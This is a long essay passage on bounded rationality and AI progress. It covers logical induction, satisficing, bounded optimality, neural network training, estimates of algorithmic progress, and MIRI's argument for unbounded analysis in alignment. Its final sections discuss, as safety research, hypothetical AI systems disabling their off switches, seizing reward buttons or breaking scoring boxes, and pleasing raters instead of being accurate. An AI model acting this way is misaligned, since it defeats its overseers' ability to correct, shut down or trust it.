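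2. It then searches for prices at which this combined trader can gain almost nothing, whatever turns out to be true. Such prices exist because the rules require a trader's orders to change smoothly with the price. If the trader wants to buy a share, a higher price reduces the demand.
3. These become the prices for the day, and the next round begins.

The daily gains shrink so fast that their total stays limited. If any efficient trader could make unlimited profits, the combined trader would also make them, because it always includes a small share of that strategy. Therefore, no efficient trader can make unlimited profits. Unlike Solomonoff's method, the algorithm is computable. It runs finitely many programs each day and stops each one at a time limit, so it doesn't need to determine whether a program would have stopped by itself.

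Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It finds suitable prices by brute force. To enforce the budgets, it also has to check every combination of true and false that is still possible for the undecided statements, and 100 such statements can have up to about 10³⁰ combinations. It has no way to choose which questions are worth computing time.

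There is also no algorithm for calculating how long to wait for a good answer. Suppose there were one that could find, for any provable statement and any price below $1, a day after which the statement's price would stay above that level. An unprovable statement's price settles below $1, so for some level it would eventually be too low after the calculated day. A search through all possible proofs would eventually find a proof of every provable statement. Running both checks would therefore decide which statements are provable, which no algorithm can do.

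The result therefore helps little with a single question like whether White can force a win. Its strongest guarantees concern long series of similar statements, and it may assign a poor probability to an isolated statement until that statement is proved or disproved. Logical induction had some success as a theory. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) lists a machine learning researcher's very positive review of it among the reasons for giving MIRI a larger grant.

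### Deciding when to stop thinking

Logical induction is about what to believe in the long run, but an agent with a deadline also has to decide when to stop thinking. The economist Herbert Simon worked on this problem. Economic theory often assumed that people and firms make perfect choices, and he objected that they have limited time and ability to calculate. He proposed that they *satisfice*, which means that they consider options until they find one that meets a preset standard, and then take it.

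Suppose someone is looking for a flat, and the value of each flat is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Each viewing costs 0.02. If the standard is a, a flat exactly at that standard is worth a, and one more viewing would improve on it by (1 − a)² / 2 on average. Viewing another flat is worthwhile as long as this is more than 0.02, so the best standard is

a = 1 − √(2 × 0.02) = 0.8.

With this standard, the buyer views five flats on average and takes one worth about 0.9, which leaves 0.8 after the cost of the viewings. A buyer who ignored that cost and viewed 100 flats would get a better one, worth about 0.99, but would end up much worse off because the viewings would cost 2.

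The statistician I. J. Good made a more general proposal in 1971. He called ordinary perfect rationality type I, and defined *type II rationality* as maximising expected utility "taking into account deliberation costs". Expected utility is the average value of an action's possible results, weighted by probability. Under type II rationality, a chess program with three minutes per move should examine whichever positions lead it to the best choice in that time.

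Choosing what to think about also takes thought, and Russell and Subramanian point out in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* that this choice is often harder than the original problem. For any single chess position, the ideal deliberation is a short one that happens to end with the best move, but a program would have to know the best move to find that deliberation. They also criticise work on satisficing for adjusting the standard while leaving the rest of the agent's design fixed.

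### The best program for a machine

Russell and Subramanian propose judging whole programs instead of individual actions or deliberations. A program is *bounded-optimal* if no other program that can run on the same machine does better on average in the environments where it has to work. In symbols, the best program is

l* = arg max V(l, M, E),

where l runs over all the programs for the machine M, and V is the average value of what l achieves in the environments E. Time spent computing needs no separate penalty, because V counts only what happens in the world. A chess program that finds a brilliant move after its clock has run out has lost the game.

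A program for full minimax would satisfy what Russell and Subramanian call *calculative rationality*, since it eventually returns the right move, but stopping it early doesn't make it a good program. Suppose it examines complete 80-ply games one at a time, changing the latest move it can each time. After three minutes on Shannon's machine, it has examined 180 million games. That is fewer than the 30⁶ ways to play the last six plies, so all of these games begin with the same 74 plies. The program has examined only one of its 30 possible first moves, while a five-ply search with Shannon's crude formula would have compared all 30 in less than half a minute.

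A numerical example from Russell and Subramanian gives the same result. A machine can run three procedures for choosing an action, and a procedure that does not finish returns nothing. The last two columns show the average value under a fixed deadline of six seconds and under a deadline equally likely to fall at any time in the first ten seconds.

| Program | Time needed | Value if it finishes | Six-second deadline | Random deadline |
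|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 2 s | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| Medium | 5 s | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Thorough | 7 s | 0.7 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Quick, then medium | 7 s | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.25 |

With unlimited time, the thorough procedure is best, but it has produced nothing after six seconds. The best program for a six-second deadline is therefore the medium procedure, which is a different procedure rather than a shortened version of the thorough one. Under the random deadline, running the quick procedure before the medium one does as well as running the medium one alone, because it gives an answer after two seconds but finishes the medium procedure two seconds later than it otherwise would.

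A sequence can also be strictly better than any single procedure. Russell and Subramanian simulated a machine that reads postcodes on letters arriving at irregular intervals. It had 40 neural networks to choose from, and the slower ones were more accurate. At the best arrival rate, about six letters a minute, the optimal sequence of networks did about 7% better than the best single network without any extra computing power. The sequence's advantage grew as the intervals became more irregular.

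In some games, limits on computing change which behaviour is rational. Two players in the prisoner's dilemma both do better if they cooperate than if they both defect, but each gains by defecting whatever the other does. If the number of rounds is known, players with unlimited computing power defect every time, because there is no reason to cooperate in the last round, so there is none in the round before it, and so on back to the first. Abraham Neyman stated a theorem in 1985, which Papadimitriou and Yannakakis proved in 1994, that players with limited memory can have an almost fully cooperative equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player gains by changing only their own. A player who can't count all the rounds can't carry out a plan to defect only at the end.

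### Finding the best program

Bounded optimality may only move the difficulty from the agent to its designer. Aaronson reports the mathematician Gil Kalai's suggestion that an efficient program for human-like conversation might exist but take exponential resources to find, in which case people might never be able to write it.

Russell and Subramanian can partly answer this. A designer has to find a program only once, before it has to meet any deadline, so the computation used to find it can be spread over every later use. AlphaZero's training used thousands of chips, but the finished program ran on four. The search is also manageable if the designer considers a small enough class of programs. With 40 networks, the postcode machine has 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, possible sequences that run networks in order of quality. Russell and Subramanian's algorithm builds the best sequence step by step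 and reuses its earlier results. If the networks' running times are 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 40, they total 820, and the algorithm needs only about 40² × 820 = 1.3 million steps.

They also define a weaker goal. A program is *asymptotically bounded-optimal* if, on sufficiently complex problems, it does at least as well as any other program once its machine is faster by some fixed factor. With this goal, a designer can build one program for an unknown deadline. The program runs the best procedure for a deadline of one second, then the best for two, four, eight and so on, and returns the best result when time runs out. On a machine four times as fast, its answer is always at least as good as that of a program designed for the actual deadline. The factor of four comes from the doubling, as it did in Hutter's algorithm.

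Russell and Subramanian imagine a personal computer with eight megabytes of memory, which can hold 2⁶⁷¹⁰⁸⁸⁶⁴ different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Because the chess clock ends every game, testing all these programs against a fixed set of opponents would eventually finish. The best chess program could therefore be found with unlimited computing power, but, as with chess itself, there is no known solution that works with limited computing power. Russell and Subramanian admit that strict bounded optimality is probably a difficult goal for large classes of programs.

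The best program a machine can run is a more practical standard for chess programs than perfect play. At least one program on the machine meets it, and a match can show which of two programs comes closer. Stockfish's developers run such matches whenever they test a change on Fishtest. They don't know how far Stockfish is from the best program for its hardware, and that program may be so different that no series of small improvements would lead to it.

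## From known methods to working systems in modern AI

AlphaZero's network began with random weights, and training had to find better ones. Mathematicians proved in 1989 that a large enough network has good weights for almost any task. Like Zermelo's theorem about chess, the proof showed that a solution exists but gave no practical way to find it. Twenty-three years later, image-recognition results convinced most researchers that neural networks worked.

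### A proof that good weights exist

In a simple network, one layer of *units* stands between the input and the output. Each unit multiplies the inputs by its weights, adds up the results, and puts the total through a fixed S-shaped curve, s, that rises from 0 to 1. The output is a weighted sum of the n units:

f(x) = a₁ × s(w₁·x + b₁) + … + aₙ × s(wₙ·x + bₙ).

Here x stands for the inputs, and training can adjust every a, w and b. In 1989, George Cybenko and, independently, Kurt Hornik and colleagues proved versions of the *universal approximation theorem* for networks like this. The theorem applies to any continuous function on a closed, bounded region, such as all pictures whose pixels have brightness between 0 and 1. For any tolerance, however small, some network of this form stays within that tolerance of the function everywhere in the region.

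In a network with one input, a large weight makes a unit's curve so steep that it is almost a step, and a sum of small steps makes a staircase that follows the function. If the input runs from 0 to 1 and the function never changes faster than its input, a staircase with 50 steps, each 0.02 wide, stays within about 0.01 of the function.

With more inputs and a second layer of units, a network can divide the region into small boxes and give each box its own value, which makes it a lookup table like Shannon's dictionary of chess positions. At 50 divisions per input, ten inputs need 50¹⁰, or about 10¹⁷, boxes, and a grey picture of 28 by 28 pixels needs about 10¹³³². Functions with a helpful pattern need far fewer units, but no design can avoid this growth for every function of this kind, because there are too many such functions to describe with a modest number of weights of limited precision.

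The theorem doesn't show whether a given task has a helpful pattern. It also assumes the function is known, but nobody can write down the function that takes a picture and returns "cat" or "dog", and a programmer has only labelled examples.

### Why training is hard in theory

In 1988 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that, even for a network with three units, it can be hard to find weights that give the right output for every example in a list. Two units receive the inputs, and the third combines their outputs. Each unit outputs yes or no, depending on whether its weighted total reaches a threshold. The problem they proved hard is deciding whether such weights exist.

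A computer with unlimited time could solve this problem by brute force, since each unit can divide a finite list of examples in only finitely many ways. But Blum and Rivest showed that the problem is *NP-complete*, so a polynomial-time method for it would provide one for every problem whose solutions are quick to check, including factoring. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

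Their proof translates a known NP-complete puzzle into training examples. The puzzle gives a list of people and some groups of them, and asks for a way to divide the people into two teams so that no group is entirely on one team. The network has one input per person, and the examples are:

- All inputs 0: yes.
- A 1 for a single person: no.
- A 1 for every member of a group: yes.

Blum and Rivest added examples that force the network to output yes only when its first two units both do. For each person, at least one of those units must output no, and the person joins that unit's team. If a whole group joined the same team, each member's weight alone would pull the unit's total below its threshold. Their combined weights would pull it lower still, so the network would wrongly output no for the group. Perfect weights therefore give a solution to the puzzle, and any solution can be turned into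 perfect weights.

In practice, people train networks with billions of weights by *gradient descent*. The program measures the network's error on some examples, moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats. Gradient descent has no general guarantee of finding the best weights, but it usually finds good ones.

This doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns a perfect fit, the worst possible set of examples, and a network with no units to spare. Practitioners accept some errors and can choose a larger network. Size seems to help a great deal. In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues gave training pictures random labels, so that no pattern connected the two, and ordinary gradient descent still fitted them almost perfectly. (The resulting networks were useless on new pictures, so a perfect fit is not enough either.)

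Blum and Rivest's result makes it very unlikely that any fast training method always works, but it does not rule out one that usually works. Researchers had to find out by experiment which networks gradient descent could train.

### From backpropagation to image recognition

Gradient descent requires calculating how the error changes with each weight. *Backpropagation* does this for every weight with about as much computation as a few runs of the network. It starts from the error at the output and works back through the layers with the chain rule of calculus, reusing its intermediate results. Changing one weight at a time and rerunning the network would take 60 million runs for a single step in a network with 60 million weights. Several people discovered backpropagation, and David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it widely known in 1986.

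By 1989 Yann LeCun's group at Bell Laboratories had used backpropagation to train a network that read handwritten digits. The network was *convolutional*, meaning it applied the same small set of weights at every place in the picture, so it could learn to recognise a stroke once instead of separately for each position.

Networks with many layers were still difficult to train. Backpropagation multiplies the error signal by the slope of the S-shaped curve at each layer, and this slope is at most 1/4 for the usual curve. After ten layers, these slopes alone can shrink the signal by a factor of 4¹⁰, or about a million, so the early layers hardly learn.

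In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a convolutional network, now known as AlexNet, in the ImageNet competition. For 15.3% of the test pictures, the right label was not among its five guesses. The runner-up's figure was 26.2%. AlexNet still used backpropagation and gradient descent, with several additions:

- Its units output zero for a negative total and the total itself otherwise. The slope of an active unit is 1, so the signal doesn't shrink in the same way.
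- *Dropout* switched off a random half of the units in some layers at each training step, which kept the network from relying too much on any few of them.
- ImageNet, a collection that Fei-Fei Li's group had first released in 2009, provided 1.2 million labelled training pictures.
- Two graphics processors made for computer games trained the network's 60 million weights in less than a week.

A later experiment gives some idea of how much the new training methods helped by themselves. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) describes how Andrej Karpathy rebuilt LeCun's 1989 network in 2022, keeping its original size but using a modern measure of error, a modern form of gradient descent and modern protection against memorising the examples. These changes reduced its error rate by 60%. As with Stockfish on old processors, this doesn't show that anyone in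 1989 could have found the improvements.

### How much the methods have improved

Researchers usually measure progress in training methods by how much less computation a newer method needs to reach the same result. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, trained a series of image networks until each matched the accuracy of AlexNet, a network from 2012. The best network of 2019 needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet, because it made 22 times fewer passes through the training images and each pass took half as much computation. Over the same seven years, Moore's law, the doubling of chip density about every two years, made hardware about 11 times more efficient. The two gains multiply, so this accuracy became nearly 500 times cheaper to reach.

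The result depends on some arbitrary choices. AlexNet had reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data. If its designers had stopped there, Hernandez and Brown would have measured a 30-fold gain instead of a 44-fold one.

Ho and colleagues applied the same idea to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They started from a *scaling law*, a formula for how a model's prediction error falls as the model gets larger and trains on more text. They assumed that better methods have the same effect as multiplying model size and training text by a factor that grows exponentially over time. The best fit implied that the computation needed to reach a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

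Their trend, extended from 2014 to 2023, gives a gain of about 22,000 times, though no pair of models in their data showed a gain of that size. Physical computing power grew about a millionfold in the same period. Using Shapley values, as in the chess example, they credited 60–95% of the improvement in performance to computing power and the rest to methods.

### Why newer estimates disagree

Benchmarks, the standard tests for AI systems, quickly become too easy to separate the best models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, much as Elo ratings do for chess players. The expected score depends on the difference between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty. They then assumed that

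C = k × log F + b,

where C is capability, F is the computation used in training, and b is the quality of the methods and data. Among leading models, b rose by about 0.30 a year. The value of k, which measures how much capability extra computation buys, came from Meta's Llama models, and averaged 0.168. The yearly saving in computation is therefore e^(0.297/0.168), or about sixfold.

Small differences in k change the result a lot because k is in the exponent. The estimated yearly saving in computation is about 4-fold using the Llama 2 models and about 20-fold using the Llama 3.1 models, and the full range is 1-fold to 50-fold. The formula also assumes that better methods save the same proportion of computation in small and large training runs.

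Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found evidence against that last assumption. They removed improvements from small transformers and measured how much more computation the models then needed. Multiplying the separate effects predicted a combined 21.7-fold gain over an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold. After including published estimates for other improvements, they could explain a gain of less than 100-fold at small scale, far below 22,000-fold.

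They then trained LSTMs and transformers of different sizes. At a low level of performance, the transformer needed about 8 times less computation, and at a higher level about 29 times less. The gap grows because the transformer's error falls faster as computation increases. If the LSTM's error falls as C⁻ᵃ and the transformer's as C⁻ᵇ, the transformer's advantage grows as

C^(1 − a/b).

For example, if a/b were 0.75, giving the LSTM 10,000 times as much computation would multiply the transformer's advantage by ten, even with no new inventions.

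Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to the scale of notable models in 2023:

| Change | Saving in computation |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352× |
| Better balance between model size and amount of text | 3.7× |
| Changes that help equally at every scale | 2.6× |
| Total | about 3,360× |

On this estimate, two changes account for 88% of the progress, measured on a logarithmic scale, and the rate of progress depends on the older method used for comparison. Suppose a company trains a larger model every year and uses *mixture-of-experts*, a design that runs only part of the network for each word. Its methods appear to improve by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but they stay twice as good every year when compared with an ordinary transformer.

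The total is uncertain because the estimate extends the results of the LSTM experiments to training runs about 100,000 times larger. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that those experiments were tiny. But the two types of network differed more at the larger sizes tested, so a single yearly rate for every scale is probably wrong.

Researchers also disagree about how much algorithmic progress comes from data. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that much of what people call better algorithms is better training text. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this by combining public model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years, a crossed experiment like the one that separates chess programs from their hardware. At the largest scale they tried, newer text cut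 the computation needed by a factor of 12, and newer designs cut it by a factor of 3.7.

Those two figures multiply to 44, but moving to the 2025 design and the 2025 text together cut the computation needed by a factor of 1.57 a year, or only about 15 over the six years. Patel and Han describe the gains as mostly independent because they roughly add up in test scores, but they clearly don't multiply as savings in computation. The models were also small and the tests easy. Patel and Han suspect that careful selection of text matters less for large models, and that the main value of better designs was to make very large training runs possible.

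A company can also train a small model on the answers of a larger one, which is called *distillation*. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's performance with 3% of the training computation. The 3% excludes the computation used to train the larger model, just as the speed of the searchless chess transformer excludes Stockfish's searches.

Distillation helps explain the highest estimates of algorithmic progress, which measure how quickly others can match an existing result. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) found that the computation needed to match a given capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 per year between 2023 and 2025. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), however, attributes progress at the frontier mainly to a nearly 5,000-fold increase in computation, while the computation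 needed to reach modest levels of capability fell by a factor of up to 8,000.

| Estimate | Yearly saving | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | 1.7× | Image recognition, 2012–2019 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | About 3× | Predicting text, 2012–2023 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1× | Gain over LSTMs as training runs grew |
| Patel and Han | 1.57× | Small models, public designs and text |
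| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6× (1–50×) | Many benchmarks combined |
| MIRI | 16–60× | Catching up with earlier models |

Epoch AI's reviewer guesses that algorithmic progress is about 10 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes that three well-known estimates are all about 3 or 4 times a year. Their similarity is less reassuring than it seems, because one is the trend for predicting text, one is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and one is based on the price of running finished models.

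### Sutton's bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of *reinforcement learning*, in which programs learn from rewards, published "The Bitter Lesson" in 2019. He argues that researchers have repeatedly put their effort in the wrong place:

1. Computation becomes exponentially cheaper over time.
2. Researchers tend to work as if their program's computing power were fixed, which makes human knowledge look like the best way to improve it. But soon after a typical project ends, far more computing power is available.
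3. Building in knowledge competes with using computation. It takes up researchers' time and can complicate a program in ways that make it worse at using more computing power.
4. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, general methods that used more computation eventually won.
5. Search and learning are the two general methods that seem to keep improving as computation grows.
6. Researchers should therefore build in ways of discovering things, not what people have already discovered.

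Sutton's chess example is Deep Blue's 1997 defeat of Kasparov, which he attributes to massive, deep search. He says this dismayed researchers who had tried to use human understanding of the game. Deep Blue supports him less than this suggests, because its designers worked on its chess knowledge instead of making it faster still. Better support comes from the teams that stopped selecting moves by how promising they looked in the 1970s, from AlphaZero, and from Stockfish, whose developers deleted their hand-written evaluation function.

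Knowledge and computation do not always compete, though. Stockfish, for example, benefits from both hand-picked inputs and faster computers.

Whether a general method improves with computation also depends on the method. Full minimax is general, but chess programs needed alpha-beta pruning, which someone had to discover, to benefit much from faster machines. Similarly, LSTMs learn from data as transformers do, but if Gundlach and colleagues are right, an LSTM would have needed hundreds of times as much computation as a transformer by 2023. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton in 2019 that human ingenuity had also produced the successful networks, citing the use of convolution for images.

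This reply refutes the claim that computing power makes insight unnecessary, but Sutton's argument doesn't depend on that claim. His advice is about which insights to look for. Backpropagation, alpha-beta pruning and the transformer are ideas about how to learn or search, and none depends on facts about chess or cats. Selecting good training text is a harder case, because it often relies on people's judgement about content. If selection matters less for larger models, as Patel and Han suspect, that would fit his argument.

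### AI systems that find better methods

People discovered all of these methods, but AI systems now find some improvements themselves. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, searches for programs. A person supplies a starting program and a second program that scores candidates. Language models propose changes, the computer runs and scores the results, and the best candidates are changed further. AlphaEvolve needs a quick way to check answers, as Levin's universal search does, but its language models propose mostly sensible programs instead of every possible one.

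One of AlphaEvolve's results improves on Strassen's method of multiplying matrices. Applied twice, Strassen's method multiplies two 4-by-4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve found a way to do it with 48 when the entries are complex numbers. Used repeatedly on large n-by-n matrices, the new method reduces the growth in work from n²·⁸¹ to n²·⁷⁹.

AlphaEvolve also sped up an important part of the software that trains Google's Gemini models by 23%, which shortened training by 1%. These figures would be consistent with that part taking about 5% of the original training time, in which case speeding it up further could never save more than that 5%.

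The same limit applies to a result in Anthropic's "When AI builds itself" (June 2026). Anthropic gives its models working code that trains a small language model and asks them to make the code run as fast as possible. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52 times with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a 4-times speed-up. The gains are large, but Anthropic measured them itself, on a fixed task with an exact score and a known goal. If work of this kind took up half the time of a research project, doing it 52 times faster would make the whole project just under twice as fast.

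People are also poor judges of how much AI speeds up their work. In early 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomised trial with experienced programmers on 246 tasks from their own open-source projects. The programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, but afterwards believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. AI tools have improved greatly since then, so the 19% is out of date, but the gap between belief and measurement is still a reason to be careful with companies' estimates of their own productivity.

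Overall progress did speed up around April 2024. Until then, the best models had been improving by 0.35 units a year on the scale of Ho and colleagues, and afterwards they improved by 0.69 units a year. But this change came more than a year before Anthropic measured its largest speed-ups, and the most likely cause is reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The method also detected an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that had none.

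Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses an economic model to ask when AI research could keep accelerating without more chips or people. Both the share of research tasks that AI can do and the amount of work it does per unit of computation have to grow fast enough. Tasks left to humans slow the research as a whole, and as AI takes on more tasks, the same number of chips has to cover them all.

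For each, Tadepalli estimates how many doublings result from one doubling of research effort. Acceleration requires more than one in both cases. His central estimates are 3.45 for the share of tasks and 1.07 for efficiency. He measures the share of tasks by how far automation raises the limit that human work places on research. Acceleration occurred in 49% of his simulations. Most of the uncertainty he could trace came from the rate of efficiency progress, for which he had to combine published estimates that differ by a factor of ten.

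His model leaves out the computation that researchers need for experiments and training runs, which could be the tighter limit. If most past gains came from using a few ideas at larger scale, as Gundlach and colleagues argue, AI systems could not repeat those gains just by thinking of more ideas. Improving training data may be easier to automate. Patel and Han report that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt suggested automated researchers could find many improvements to the data by training models on different data and comparing the results. But Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

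## Whether to solve a problem in principle before solving it in practice

Companies trained the networks behind modern AI without first working out how a finished network should do its task. In the 2010s, researchers at MIRI argued that this was a dangerous way to build AI systems much more capable than people. They wanted to find out what such a system should do with unlimited computing power before looking for a version that real machines could run. Other AI safety researchers doubted that the theory would ever apply to real systems.

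### The argument for starting with an unlimited computer

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a senior researcher at MIRI, called this method *unbounded analysis*. He and Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, applied it to *AI alignment*, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If nobody can write a program that solves a problem on an unlimited computer, nobody can write one that solves it on a real computer.
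2. Someone who can't write the program for an unlimited computer doesn't yet understand what the task involves, since a lack of computing power can't be the obstacle.
3. Unbounded solutions supply concepts that practical programs need, as game trees did for chess.
4. Nobody can write a program that would reliably pursue an intended goal, even on an unlimited computer.
5. Alignment researchers should therefore look for unbounded solutions first.

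Soares did not think testing alone could make a very capable system safe. In MIRI's 2015 essay on its approach, he described a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used a genetic algorithm, a program that repeatedly varies and selects designs, to produce an oscillating circuit. One design used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer, without the capacitors that human designers rely on. If Bird and Layzell had tested only in a simulation without radio waves, they would not have noticed that the search could go wrong in this way. Soares expected more powerful searches to find stranger solutions, so he wanted designers to understand how a search works as well as test its results.

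An exact formula also makes it harder for people to misunderstand each other when they argue about a proposal. When critics pointed out that Hutter's AIXI would take control of its own reward signal, nobody could reply that Hutter had meant something else, because the formula specifies what AIXI does.

Soares's *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (2016) includes an email in which Yudkowsky explains how he expected the work to progress. In his example, an AI system that gets 10 points for finishing a task and none if someone switches it off has a reason to disable its off switch. Stuart Armstrong's idea of *utility indifference* is, in its simplest form, to give the system 10 points for being switched off too. But a system that gains nothing either way has no reason to keep the switch working. Yudkowsky says that Armstrong's original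 proposal failed completely, but he still counts it as progress because it turned a vague worry into a problem people could work on. The next stage is a solution that assumes unlimited computing power, and a version that works with real machine learning comes much later. He expected the useful part of any solution to be simple, and he didn't expect the complicated mathematics around it to carry over to real systems.

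### The diamond problem

Soares sorts open problems in AI by whether anyone knows how to solve them by brute force. He counts computer vision as one with a known brute-force solution. The solution uses an indestructible box that shows pictures, asks questions about them and scores the answers. On an unlimited computer, a version of AIXI that considers only programs up to some length would learn to answer very well. The box has to be indestructible because otherwise the program's best plan would probably be to break it open and set the score itself, like the cleaning robot that takes control of its reward button.

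MIRI's diamond problem has no such box. A computer the size of Jupiter has internet access, factories and laboratories, and its task is to make as much diamond as possible. Diamond here means carbon atoms that each have bonds to four other carbon atoms. Soares gives a simplified outline of what its program would have to do:

1. Build a model of the world from its observations.
2. Predict what would happen if it carried out various plans.
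3. Rank the predicted futures by how much diamond they contain, and carry out the best plan.

Brute force can handle the first step in one sense, by finding programs that predict the computer's observations. But these programs only output predicted sensor readings, and nothing in them marks which parts of their memory stand for carbon atoms. Suppose two programs predict the same camera images, but one keeps a list of atoms with their positions and the other tracks only protons, neutrons and electrons. A routine that counts entries labelled "carbon" works on the first program but finds no diamond in the second, although both describe the same world. If the computer switches from the first model to the second because the second predicts better, its goal no longer refers to anything.

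A person could instead press a reward button whenever the computer makes diamond. The programmers can find the reward signal in any model, because they know which input it arrives on. But the computer then has an incentive to control the button, and the programmers still haven't given it the goal of making diamond. Soares therefore thinks the diamond problem differs in kind from vision or chess. He adds that people don't know how to do the second and third steps by brute force either.

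MIRI tried to work on only some problems of this sort. Soares looked for ones that mathematicians could make progress on, that ordinary AI research was unlikely to solve, and that people could not safely leave to an AI system. The last condition matters because an AI system could do much of the later design work, but only if people already had grounds to trust its reasoning.

### Finding a solution without understanding it

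Any program that runs on a real computer also runs on an unlimited one, so the first premise is true, provided both programs must meet the same standard. Deep Blue's program, unchanged, would still make mistakes on an unlimited computer, so it is not an unbounded solution to perfect chess. But it doesn't follow that people must find the unbounded solution first. Euclid's algorithm is exact and fast, so whoever discovered it had both solutions at once. Soares cites Turing and Church as people who developed a theory before the machines existed. However, Babbage had designed a general-purpose computer a century earlier, and Konrad Zuse built a working one in 1941, mainly for engineering calculations.

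The first two premises are about writing a program, but training is a way to get a program without writing it, as with image-recognition networks. Soares could reply that people already knew how to solve vision by brute force, unlike the diamond problem. They understood what counted as success and how to search for it, even though they didn't understand the particular solution that the search would find.

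He said the same about language in 2015. If an indestructible box produced conversations, asked questions about them and scored the answers for accuracy, a brute-force program could learn to answer well. He added that language processing was nowhere near solved in practice. On this account, the later success of language models doesn't contradict his view. With unlimited computing power, their basic training task, predicting the next piece of a text, has an even simpler solution in Solomonoff induction, since the text itself contains the right answers.

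That reply works well for predicting text but less well for the assistants that companies build from language models. Nobody has an exact definition of a helpful and honest answer. Companies train their models partly on people's ratings, and a model can raise its rating by pleasing the rater instead of being right, much as Soares's program could raise its score by breaking the box. Yet the resulting assistants are useful most of the time. People have therefore found a fairly good bounded solution without having an unbounded one, which is evidence against using the first two premises to decide what to work on. This evidence may not extend to stronger models, because a method that works when the model is weaker than its raters may fail when the model is better than they are at finding ways to please them.

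In MIRI's discussion of the essay on the forum LessWrong, Jacob Cannell, a critic of the approach, suggested that more computing power might even make the problem harder, because a machine that could look very far ahead would need values that made sense in an enormous number of possible futures. Soares answered that the machine could always leave its extra computing power unused. This is correct, but it doesn't address the objection of another commenter, Kaj Sotala, who thought that imagining an unlimited computer could lead researchers to study the wrong problem.

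Sotala's example was the diamond problem. An unlimited computer can replace its description of atoms with one true description of everything at the lowest level, so researchers ask what happens to its goal when carbon atoms disappear from the model. A real machine would never have the computing power to do that. It would keep several models, use the detailed ones only when the extra accuracy justified the computing time, and continue to define its goals in terms of atoms. It would still have to connect the atoms in one model with the smaller particles in another, but Sotala expected AI researchers to solve that problem anyway, because any generally capable machine would need to do this. This seems right about the order of work but is less reassuring about safety, since a machine may connect its models well enough to act effectively without keeping the goal that people intended.

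Soares also asked Cannell what a programmer from the future would say about how an AI system builds its model of the world. Soares expected the programmer to explain the method, but he also suggested that the programmer might not know either, because "it's just a big neural net that I trained for a long time". Cannell thought future systems would mostly be neural networks whose programmers knew in some detail what the circuits were doing. The answer Soares thought less likely has turned out to be closer to the truth than what either man expected, although researchers can now explain some parts of what happens inside a network. In the same discussion, another commenter wrote that nobody sincerely believed superintelligent AI made of deep neural networks was just around the corner. Someone replied in 2025 that this was now "deeply ironic to read".

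### How much of a safe system must people understand?

Soares's case for theory was about safety, so the fact that training produces capable systems does not refute it. The disagreement is over whether training and testing can also make those systems safe. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* records a 2013 discussion of this, in which Dario Amodei, later Anthropic's chief executive, asked whether a safe AI system could include a vision module that Google had trained and nobody fully understood. He thought the rest of the system could learn the module's limitations and allow for them.

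Yudkowsky didn't object to the module if it only estimated facts and used a well-understood learning method. He was much more nervous about trained parts that decide how a system changes its own code, because a mistake there could permanently alter the system's goals. He also thought engineers could take parts from an existing AI system and put them into a safe design, but probably couldn't add a safe design to a finished system. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, was less convinced that safety had to be there from the start. He thought more technical work on safety would let developers add it later, while starting with safety would take less technical work but more effort to persuade developers.

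They also disagreed about statistical evidence. Suppose someone draws 1,000 good items from a barrel whose contents don't change. Under a standard rule, the next item has about a 1 in 1,002 chance of being bad. Yudkowsky accepted calculations like this, but not as evidence about superintelligence, because the conditions would not stay the same. A system that behaves well in 10,000 simulations faces a different situation when it acts in the real world, and it may also have gained abilities that it never had during testing. Steinhardt doubted that a method good enough to work so often would suddenly recommend something terrible, since the brain, for example, does not depend on a single part that could fail in this way when it makes decisions.

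### An agent that has to trust its successor

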